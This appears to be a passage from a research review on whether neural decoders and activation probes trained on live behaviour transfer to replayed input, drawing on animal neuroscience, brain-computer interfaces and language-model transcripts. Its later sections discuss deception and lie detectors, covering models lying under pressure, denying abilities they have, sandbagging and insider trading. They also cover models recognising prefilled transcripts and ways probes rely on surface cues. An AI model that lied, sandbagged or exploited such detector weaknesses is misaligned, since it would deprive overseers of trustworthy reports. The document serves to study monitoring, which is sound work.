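Neuroscientists have made parts of the live-versus-replay comparison in animal brains. Most experiments compare neural activity in the two conditions, which can show that the activity changes but not whether a decoder would still work after the change. A few train a decoder in one condition and test it in the other.

### Zebrafish in a virtual environment

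Ahrens, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Two-photon calcium imaging during fictive navigation in virtual environments*, studied zebrafish larvae whose muscles were paralysed with a toxin. Electrodes on the tail still picked up the commands from their motor neurons, and a computer used these commands to move an image on a screen below the fish. Stronger signals on the left side turned the virtual fish left, and the sum of both sides drove it forward. Meanwhile, a microscope recorded individual neurons through a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. The fish felt no movement of their muscles or the water, so the screen was their only feedback on their swimming.

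In one experiment, a fish steered for five minutes through a bright environment with dark patches, then saw the same images again without control over them (a self-replay). Ahrens and colleagues describe the activity of one forebrain neuron as identical in the two periods. Two other neurons in the same fish also followed the images, but the strength of their responses differed during the replay. In another fish, a neuron in the inferior olive, part of the hindbrain, behaved very differently in the two periods. Its activity followed the swimming commands, which had also changed. That fish swam fairly steadily while in control, but alternated between pauses and vigorous bursts during the replay.

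These are single neurons chosen as illustrations, so they do not show how much of the brain changes. The study also did not test whether a decoder trained in one period worked in the other. A probe for brightness that relied on the first neuron would probably have worked in both periods, while one that relied on motor-related neurons could have failed even if the fish saw the images the same way.

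The replay was also incomplete, because experimenters cannot replace the commands that a fish's brain generates with recorded ones, as they can with an agent's previous action. During the replay, the brain received old images together with new commands, and the fish's attempts to swim no longer affected the images.

### Feedback on current and past fluctuations

Buckley and Toyoizumi (2018), in *A theory of how active behavior stabilises neural activity*, explain why activity can differ even when the sensory input is exactly the same. Their model reduces the activity of the brain to a single number B, which decays towards zero with time constant τ while internal noise ξ pushes it up and down. Without any input,

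dB_o/dt = −B_o/τ + ξ_o

When the animal is in control, its activity changes what it does, and so what it senses. The model adds this feedback with strength w:

dB_c/dt = −B_c/τ + wB_c + ξ_c

In a swimming fish, w is negative. If activity happens to rise, the fish swims harder, the image slows down, and the new input pushes activity back down.

In the replay, the brain receives the recorded input wB_c, but its internal noise is new:

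dB_r/dt = −B_r/τ + wB_c + ξ_r

The recorded input corrects fluctuations that happened during the recording. It is unrelated to the current ones, so it does not counteract a chance rise in B_r and only adds another disturbance.

The size of the fluctuations follows from the three equations. If σ² is the strength of the noise, the variances are

Var_o = σ²τ/2

Var_c = Var_o / (1 − wτ)

Var_r = Var_o [1 + (wτ)² / ((1 − wτ)(2 − wτ))]

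Live feedback changes the decay rate from 1/τ to 1/τ − w, which gives the second line. In the replay, the new noise and the recorded input are independent, so their variances add up, which gives the third. With negative feedback, the prediction is therefore

Var_c < Var_o < Var_r

With Buckley and Toyoizumi's illustrative values, τ = 1.05 and w = −0.5, the variance is 34% lower under live feedback than without input and 7% higher during the replay, so the replay variance is 1.63 times the live variance. Positive feedback would make the brain fluctuate more under live feedback than during the replay.

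Suppose a left or right cue adds a constant positive or negative input to this brain, and the replay presents the same cue again. The average response to each cue is the same in both conditions, because the recording includes the average feedback, but the standard deviation of the noise is 1.28 times as large in the replay. If the cue means are 1.5 standard deviations from the threshold under live feedback, they are only 1.17 away in the replay, and the probe's accuracy falls from 93% to 88%. This is the weakened-signal pattern, even though the inputs still contain the cue and the brain processes them in the same way.

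### The model's predictions in fish and a monkey

Buckley and Toyoizumi tested the prediction on earlier recordings of 1,908 cells in 32 zebrafish. Each fish controlled only the speed of a moving striped pattern for three minutes, then saw three minutes of replay. While the fish were in control, slow fluctuations (0.01 to 0.15 Hz) were smaller on average (p = 0.046), and the activity of different cells was less correlated (p = 0.005). The first result only just passes the usual threshold of 0.05. Because the replay always came second, tiredness or habituation may have contributed to both results.

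The comparison between cells is more informative, since the model predicts which ones should change most. Using only the replay data, the researchers estimated a filter F for how the recorded swimming affected a cell and a filter G for how the cell's activity affected the fish's new swimming commands. Their product at each frequency, H = FG, measures the feedback loop that would run through that cell if the fish were in control. The predicted ratio of live to replay power is

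1 / (|H|² + |1 − H|²)

A cell outside the loop has H = 0 and a ratio of 1, so its fluctuations should not change. A cell with H = −0.5 has a ratio of 0.4. Across cells, the predicted and observed suppression had a rank correlation of 0.39, which supports the model but leaves most of the variation between cells unexplained. The cells with both strong negative feedback and strong suppression were mainly in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement.

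The fish produced more motor commands while in control, so another possible explanation is that the commands themselves suppressed the slow fluctuations. But larger increases in motor activity went with slightly more slow fluctuation (a correlation of 0.18).

The researchers also estimated F directly from the live data and got a different filter. In a live loop, swimming and the cell's activity affect each other, and a simple fit mixes the two effects. In part of the live filter, the cell's activity came before the swimming that was supposed to have caused it. When the researchers used the replay filters to predict this distortion, the error for a typical cell was 20% smaller than when they assumed the same filter in both conditions. Policy confounding can distort a probe trained on rollouts in a similar way.

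An earlier preprint, *Brain State Control by Closed-Loop Environmental Feedback* (Buckley, Tajima and colleagues, 2016), used a decoder to choose the images a macaque saw on a screen. The decoder read the activity of 128 electrodes on the surface of the monkey's brain and scored it as typical of a horizontal or a vertical grating, a pattern of parallel stripes. If the score clearly indicated one orientation, the computer showed the other for the next 100 milliseconds. In the replay, the monkey saw a recording of the same images.

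The score fluctuated less under live control at 0–1 Hz and 3–4 Hz, but more at 1–3 Hz. The researchers suggest that a delay of about 100 milliseconds in the loop may explain the increase, since a late correction can push activity further in the direction it is already moving. The same decoder therefore gave scores that fluctuated differently on identical images. The experiment did not compare how often the scores were correct.

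### Active and passive viewing in people

Van Kemenade and Muckli (2026), in *The effects of action-based predictions in early visual cortex*, transferred decoders in both directions. They scanned 26 people who judged small differences between two gratings. A tone at the start of each trial indicated whether the gratings would tilt left or right. After eight seconds, participants either pressed a button to make the gratings appear (active trials) or waited for them to appear automatically (passive trials). The wait on passive trials matched each person's average reaction time.

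For each person, the researchers trained linear classifiers to tell left from right using early visual cortex activity recorded either while the gratings were visible or during the eight seconds before they appeared.

| Classifier trained on | Active trials, gratings visible | Passive trials, gratings visible | Active trials, before gratings | Passive trials, before gratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
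| Active trials | 71.2% | 73.4% | 54.5% | 55.4% |
| Passive trials | 71.8% | 74.5% | 54.1% | 56.2% |

While the gratings were visible, the transfer loss was 1.1 points from active to passive trials and −0.6 points in the other direction. Even the 3.3-point difference between the two ceilings was not statistically significant (p = 0.097). Classifiers therefore transferred almost perfectly, although the average response of the visual cortex was clearly stronger when people triggered the gratings themselves. Comparing average responses alone would have shown a difference between the conditions but not how much of the orientation code they share.

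The classifier could also have relied on signals that were only correlated with the orientation. For each participant, the tone determined both the orientation and which finger to use on active trials, so a classifier trained on those trials could have picked up signals related to the finger. It probably did not depend on them, because it worked just as well on passive trials, where nobody pressed a button to bring up the gratings. The tone is harder to exclude because it predicted the orientation in both conditions. A classifier that detected any trace of the tone in visual cortex before the gratings appeared would also have worked on passive trials. The researchers instead interpret their result as activation of the expected orientation.

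Classifiers trained before the gratings appeared scored only 49% when tested on data from after the gratings appeared, in both active and passive trials. This is hard to explain if the earlier pattern was just a weaker version of the later one, because the earlier formula for limited data predicts that a classifier trained on a weak signal should do better on a stronger signal along the same axis. These classifiers did worse. The brain seems to have used different patterns for expecting a grating and seeing one, at least at the resolution of a scanner. That resolution also limits what the positive result shows, since Soto and Narasiwodeyar found that transfer between voxel patterns does not prove a shared neural code.

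The passive trials were not replays of the active ones. More importantly, pressing the button determined only when the gratings appeared, not what they looked like. The study suggests that triggering a predictable image barely changes how the visual cortex encodes it. It did not test what happens when each action changes the next observation over hundreds of steps.

### Engaged and passive listening in ferrets

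In studies of ferrets, the experimenter chose the sounds in both conditions and varied whether the animal had a task. Bagur, Averseng and colleagues (2018), in *Go/No-Go task engagement enhances population representation of target stimuli*, recorded 370 units (single neurons) in the primary auditory cortex of two ferrets. The animals heard series of clicks at a fast or slow rate. During the task, they had to stop licking a water spout after the target, which was one of the two rates, and in the passive condition they only listened.

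While the clicks played, a linear classifier distinguished the two kinds of sound equally well in both conditions (p = 0.29). In the silence afterwards, it did better when the ferrets were engaged. But reconstructions of the clicks' exact timing from neural activity were less accurate during the task. Engagement can therefore make one variable harder to decode without doing the same to another, so a probe for only one of them would give a misleading picture of what changed.

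During passive listening, the two responses lay on opposite sides of the baseline, at roughly equal distances. During the task, the target response moved much further from the baseline than the other. A transferred classifier might therefore need a new threshold.

*Dynamics and maintenance of categorical responses in primary auditory cortex* (Chillale, Shamma and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly whether the two conditions share a code. Two ferrets sorted six click rates into "Go" and "No-Go" sounds, and had to wait one second after a Go sound before licking for water. One ferret had to lick for low rates and the other for high rates, so "Go" did not always mean the same kind of sound. Classifiers could decode the category during the sound in both conditions, and the weights of classifiers trained in the two conditions were correlated.

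The researchers also found the axis that separated the categories during the task, after accounting for click rate, and projected activity from passive listening onto it. Responses to No-Go sounds lay close to the baseline on this axis when the ferrets were engaged, but not when they listened passively. Because the axis was the same in both cases, the shift came from a change in the neural responses and not from a difference between two sets of fitted weights. However, these comparisons of weights and projections do not give the accuracy of a transferred classifier, so they cannot be used to calculate a transfer loss.

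During the one-second wait, decoding accuracy rose in the engaged condition and fell in the passive one. The low passive accuracy could mean that a ferret with no task does not keep the category in memory. But engaged ferrets were also about to lick and expected water, and a decoder could infer the category from either. The signal rose faster on trials where the animal licked too early, which is consistent with preparation to move. Chillale and colleagues found similar category axes when they included licking and reward in their model, but they could not determine whether the signal reflected memory, preparation or expected reward.

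### Calibrating brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces provide a closer test of whether a decoder trained on prescribed input works under live control. A person who cannot move their limbs may first watch a cursor move by itself while imagining or attempting the same movement. This is called open-loop calibration because the person's brain activity does not affect the cursor. A program fits a decoder that predicts the intended movement from that activity. The person then uses the decoder to control the cursor, and the program can fit a new decoder to the activity recorded during this closed-loop control.

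Testing the first decoder under live control resembles A(rep→on), while testing the second resembles A(on→on). In *Advantages of closed-loop calibration in intracortical brain-computer interfaces for people with tetraplegia*, Jarosiewicz, Masse and colleagues (2013) compared the two kinds of calibration in people with paralysis of all four limbs. Decoders calibrated during closed-loop control worked better. They attribute part of this advantage to differences in neural activity between watching and controlling, apart from the benefit of updating a decoder during use.

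Time may confound such comparisons. According to the review *Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetics*, the signals drift, and a decoder becomes less suitable as they move away from its training data. A closed-loop decoder can therefore have an advantage just because its training data are more recent. A fair test would use new open-loop data collected at the same time as the closed-loop data.

Unlike a probe's output, the output of these decoders also becomes part of the person's input. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, another review, warns that better predictions on open-loop recordings do not necessarily lead to better control. In a constructed example, two decoders predict the cursor's velocity ten times a second. One makes independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 cm per second, and the other is always wrong by 1 cm per second in the same direction. On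 recordings, the second has half the error. But after two seconds of control without correction, the first decoder's errors have mostly cancelled out, leaving the cursor typically about 0.9 cm off, while the second decoder's errors have added up to 2 cm. A person who sees the drift can compensate by aiming to the other side, which changes the neural activity again.

An open-loop decoder's poor performance reflects both a transfer loss and the errors that build up through the cursor and the person's attempts to correct them. A probe that only reads the agent's hidden state does not cause this buildup.

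### From brains to artificial agents

Several differences between live and replayed input in animals come from things the experimenter cannot hold constant, such as arousal. In *Task-specific invariant representation in auditory cortex*, animals quickly lost interest in a listening task once licking no longer earned a reward. An artificial agent with fixed weights can change in a similar way only through its hidden state and other inputs, which the experimenter can record and restore.

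*Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (Tummala and Hartmann, 2026) reviews experiments in which people judged distance and the slant of surfaces more accurately when their own movement caused the motion on their retina than when they saw the same motion again while keeping still. Moving their own hand made little difference to how well people judged the roughness of a surface, and it made them worse at recognising flat patterns by touch. Signals related to movement can help people interpret an image, and a person who keeps still doesn't have them. The closest equivalent in an agent is a replay that leaves out the previous action. This explanation doesn't apply if the agent doesn't receive its previous action as input, or if the experimenter supplies the recorded one.

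Internal noise matters most for Buckley and Toyoizumi's model. Let D = B_r − B_c be the difference between the replayed and the live brain. Subtracting their equations removes the feedback term, because both contain the same wB_c:

dD/dt = −D/τ + ξ_r − ξ_c

If the noise is the same in both runs, the last two terms cancel. D then stays at zero if the runs start from the same state and decays to zero if they don't. This is consistent with the exact match between a rollout and its self-replay in a deterministic network. In the model, losing control does not produce a difference without new noise.

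Agents that draw a random latent variable at each step would allow a cleaner test than any animal. An experimenter could replay each rollout's observations and actions twice, once with the saved draws and once with new ones. The first replay should reproduce the original hidden states. In the second, the recorded observations would not correct the effects of the new draws. If the agent's live behaviour normally dampens such random disturbances, as a fish's swimming does, its hidden states should vary more in the second replay than in the rollout, and a probe should decode the cue less accurately.

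## Evidence from transcripts replayed through language models

When a language model writes a reply, each token it samples becomes part of its input for the next one. A conversation is therefore an on-policy rollout if the model sampled all the earlier assistant turns, even though the user's messages come from outside the model. In a foreign replay, the experimenter inserts assistant turns from another source as if the model had produced them. Researchers often call this prefilling.

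Authorship by itself cannot change the activations, because the same token prefix gives the same activations apart from rounding. But a model usually finds its own text more or less predictable than other text, and its activations can reflect the difference. The surprise of a token w is −log P(w), where P is the model's predicted distribution just before w. If the model samples w from P, the average surprise is

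Σ P(w) × (−log P(w)) = H

which is the entropy of P. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" a probability of 10%. The entropy is 0.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and so is the average surprise of the model's own samples. A script that always has "no" at this point has a surprise of 2.3 nats, while one that always has "yes" has a surprise of only 0.11.

### Factuality over a conversation

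Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested probes after both on-policy and replayed conversations, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They compiled yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They then trained a regularised logistic regression to distinguish factual from non-factual answers using the activations at the answer token. Supplying both answers let them collect activations even for answers the model would not have given. It also means that the experimenters chose the answer token in every condition, including after an on-policy conversation.

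The researchers summarised the results with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the non-factual one, and the sum runs over all questions. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out. For example, if the factual answer scores 2 and the non-factual one −1, subtracting 4 from both makes the probe classify both as non-factual but leaves the margin at 3. A negative margin requires some non-factual answers to score above the factual ones, which an offset alone cannot cause. Because the margin is a sum, a few questions with large scores can dominate it.

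The first version of the probe failed when the questions followed a short exchange in which the user declares that it is "opposite day" and the model gives two wrong answers. The margin turned negative, so the probe may have been detecting the answer that the situation called for instead of the true one. The researchers therefore added questions that followed this exchange to the training set, still labelled by their true answers, and used the resulting probe in the main experiments.

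They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious, and in the other, a model talks about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" The accuracy of Gemma's own answers also fell, from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions and from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

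The probe still worked on generic questions, so the conversations reversed the factuality direction only for answers related to the topic. The direction may encode what counts as true in the role the model is playing, while the labels describe what is true in the world. Two other results fit this explanation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the role changed. Science fiction stories, presented openly as fiction, had a much weaker effect than the conversations.

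To test whether the reversal depended on text Gemma hadn't written, the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only slightly where its replies required it. The results were qualitatively similar, and the topic-related answers reversed again. If the unfamiliar text had caused the reversal, the effect should have disappeared or become much weaker when Gemma wrote its own turns. The result is therefore evidence against a large replay effect for this variable and topic.

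However, the researchers trained the probe on questions preceded by no conversation or only the opposite-day exchange, so they measured transfer from a third condition to both the rollout and the replay. They did not train probes on either conversation, so the comparison does not test the four accuracies. Neither conversation has a ceiling, and the transfer loss between them cannot be calculated. The comparison also uses a single on-policy conversation, so it could have missed a modest difference.

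The stability of the generic questions also calls for some caution, because the researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled generic questions within the conversations, which favours layers where those questions are stable. Generic questions still held up better than topic-related ones at the other layers they analysed.

### Surprise, entropy and plans

Other variables may depend more on who wrote the text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 questions and then read one another's answers. Each model's predictions had the lowest entropy on its own answers. This result depends on the match between writer and reader, because if one model's writing were easier to predict, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's text. The difference in entropy between a model's own answers and the others'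 was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters and almost zero for those with about 2 billion.

The researchers also examined how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct encodes surprise and entropy. They sorted its hidden states by the value of each variable and averaged the states in each group. In the most relevant comparison, they kept the model and chat format the same but replaced Llama's own assistant turns with turns from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model. The averages for Llama's text and Qwen's text lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

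This resembles a rotated encoding, so a probe for surprise trained on the model's own text might fail on a replay, though Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test this. The two sets of text also differed in more than authorship, because a small model writes differently from a large one. Very surprising tokens are rare in a model's own text and may differ in kind from equally surprising tokens in a replay. Sampling error may also account for part of the angle.

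These findings are compatible with those of Lampinen and colleagues. Surprise and entropy depend directly on how well the text matches the model's predictions, while the factuality of a statement about physics does not. Good transfer for one variable therefore does not guarantee good transfer for another.

Replayed text can also conflict with what the model was about to write. When a user asks a chat model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the model has often chosen one before it writes the first word. Asvin G. and Lindsey started the answer with "Haggis is" and found that the rest had higher entropy than when the same opening followed a request to describe haggis. They found the same for the other seven topics. Anyone testing a probe for the planned topic on such a replay would need to define the label clearly, because the topic the model had chosen may differ from the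 one in the inserted text.

A decoder that predicts future text may learn different things from rollouts and replays. In a rollout, the model's activations determine the probabilities of the tokens that follow. In a replay, someone else chose those tokens, and a decoder may be able to predict them from the preceding text without learning much about the model's plans. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this argument for training on a model's own text. Replacing web text with the model's own reasoning raised the decoder's benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.274, averaged over three training runs. The subject matter changed along with the author, so authorship may explain only part of this small gain.

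### Training on a model's own lies

Lie detection is a practical test of transfer because researchers can write examples more easily than they can collect a model's own lies. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest, and another used simple role-plays. They tested the probes in more realistic settings, such as insider trading and sandbagging, and the AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

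Llama generated the test responses itself, whereas in the training set with paired instructions, the researchers supplied the statements and put the same one after both instructions. For that training set, the result resembles transfer from replays to rollouts. The probe lost little ranking accuracy in the transfer, since AUROC cannot exceed 1 and a probe trained on the test settings could have improved on these scores by at most 0.04. However, an offset in the probe's scores would not change the AUROC, and honest and deceptive responses also differ in wording, which a probe could use in both conditions.

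Transfer was worse in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), which trained detectors on models' own lies. The study put open models under pressure in 12 settings, where they denied abilities they had, agreed with users' mistakes, contradicted facts they had stated earlier, or gave false explanations of their reasoning. To distinguish lies from errors, the researchers asked for the model's belief in a neutral context, then checked whether its answer under pressure contradicted that belief.

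These detectors were Gemma 3 models fine-tuned, using small added weight matrices, to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie, rather than activation probes. The researchers trained them on half of the lie types and tested them on all of them. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on new examples of the types included in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the other types, barely better than asking a model that had not been fine-tuned. Adding more kinds of lies to the training data did not help. However, training on one kind of claimed inability did transfer to deliberately bad chess moves, which suggests that the detectors learned features shared by similar settings.

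Having the tested model write the training examples was therefore not enough to make the probes transfer to other content. The study cannot show how much authorship matters, because that would require matched lies from the tested model and another model. Label errors may also have lowered the scores. Another model rechecked the labels and changed about a quarter of them, and it was often unclear whether a model had lied or was confused.

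Changing the subject matter can also hurt activation probes. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch and colleagues (2025) tested probes for eight model behaviours. The deception probes had the largest drop in AUROC when the data came from another domain. Experimenters comparing a model's own transcripts with those from other sources should therefore match the tasks and topics before attributing a difference to authorship.

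### Tool-using agents

Agents that call tools are closer to the corridor example, because each command affects what the model reads next. A brief search found no 2026 study that trains probes on such an agent's live runs and tests them on replayed transcripts, and also does the reverse.

The closest is Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*. Their main agent, Llama-3.1-70B, carries out household tasks in a text-based environment called ALFWorld. In the live run, they asked it to write a plan before its second action. They then replayed the same actions and observations without the request and the plan, discarded whatever the model generated, and compared the hidden states before each action:

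difference = 1 − cos(h_live, h_replay)

Before the plan, when both runs had the same input, the difference between them was below 10⁻⁸. Averaged across the sampled layers, it was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. By the second action, the replay also contained the thought and action that the model had produced after planning. These could repeat parts of the plan, so the drop does not show that the model had lost information about it.

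Mehta and Datta also trained a linear probe on the live hidden states to predict the size of this difference. On unseen tasks, it explained 85% of the variation, compared with 58% for a model that used only the step number. But they trained and tested the probe only on live runs. They did not apply it to the replayed states or train another probe on those states, which would have given the remaining comparisons.

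Mehta and Datta's experiments also show how dropped reasoning can distort a replay. Some models write out their reasoning before each action, and a transcript may leave it out. When they removed earlier reasoning only from the replay, the hidden states at the layer they examined differed by 0.020 before the plan. In five pairs where both histories lacked the reasoning, that difference was zero. If the reasoning contained the only statement of a result, removing it can lower the replay ceiling. Even if the model can work out the result again from the remaining text, it may not do so by the position the probe reads.

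A probe that succeeds only when the reasoning is present may rely on evidence in the text, so its score should be compared with that of a text-only classifier. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), activation probes for whether files were locked had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.79, against 0.77 for a classifier based on word frequencies, a difference that was not statistically significant. The probes scored 0.92 to 0.96 just after the text gave a file's state but only 0.55 to 0.70 five turns later. Live and replayed transcripts therefore need to match in how recently the text mentioned the probed variable.

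The form of a tool's output can affect an agent's accuracy even if the agent can still obtain the same information. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) replayed an agent's history up to its first successful simulation and then delivered the result in two ways. On questions whose answers were in the report, the agent was correct 93.7% of the time when it received the full report and 83.7% of the time when it received an index of the report's sections and had to open the relevant parts itself. A probe applied immediately after the index might fail only because the model had not yet read the answer.

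A different system prompt can make even a model's own transcript unfamiliar. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama write under one persona, such as a pirate or a scientist, then read the text under the same persona or a different one. Llama's entropy was lowest when the personas matched. A live run and a self-replay with different system prompts would therefore differ in how surprising the text is to the model, as well as in the instructions.

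Software can also add differences that the experimenter does not see. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they had written the assistant turns in a transcript. In one case, the testing software had inserted hidden formatting tags when it reloaded messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed its answers. Some models were also more likely to say they had written a transcript if the agent in it had completed its task. The study measured only the models' answers, but a probe could pick up the same clues. If the tags appear only in replays, a probe trained to tell replays and the agent's own rollouts apart could succeed without detecting anything about authorship.

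| Difference from the live run | How it could affect a probe | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reasoning removed | Removes a written result or delays the model in working it out | Keep or remove it in both conditions |
| Tool output edited | Removes the variable or changes when the model reads it | Feed in the saved output |
| System prompt changed | Changes the role and how predictable the text is | Use the original prompt |
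| Hidden formatting added | Gives the probe a feature that identifies replays | Compare the tokens, not only the visible text |
| More successful runs in one condition | Mixes success with authorship | Match task outcomes |

A single saved transcript may not be enough for these controls. Some agent programs delete old reasoning or shorten earlier tool outputs between calls, so the final transcript can differ from what the model read at an earlier step. The experimenter should save the complete token sequence for every call and replay each one separately.

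For the foreign replay, the experimenter could have two models perform the same tasks and then feed both sets of transcripts to each model. Each set would be on-policy for one model and foreign to the other. If both models' probes have lower ceilings on the same set, those transcripts are probably harder to decode regardless of which model wrote them. If each model's ceiling is lower on the other model's transcripts, the mismatch between writer and reader is a more likely cause. Training and testing probes across the two sets would give the four accuracies for each model.
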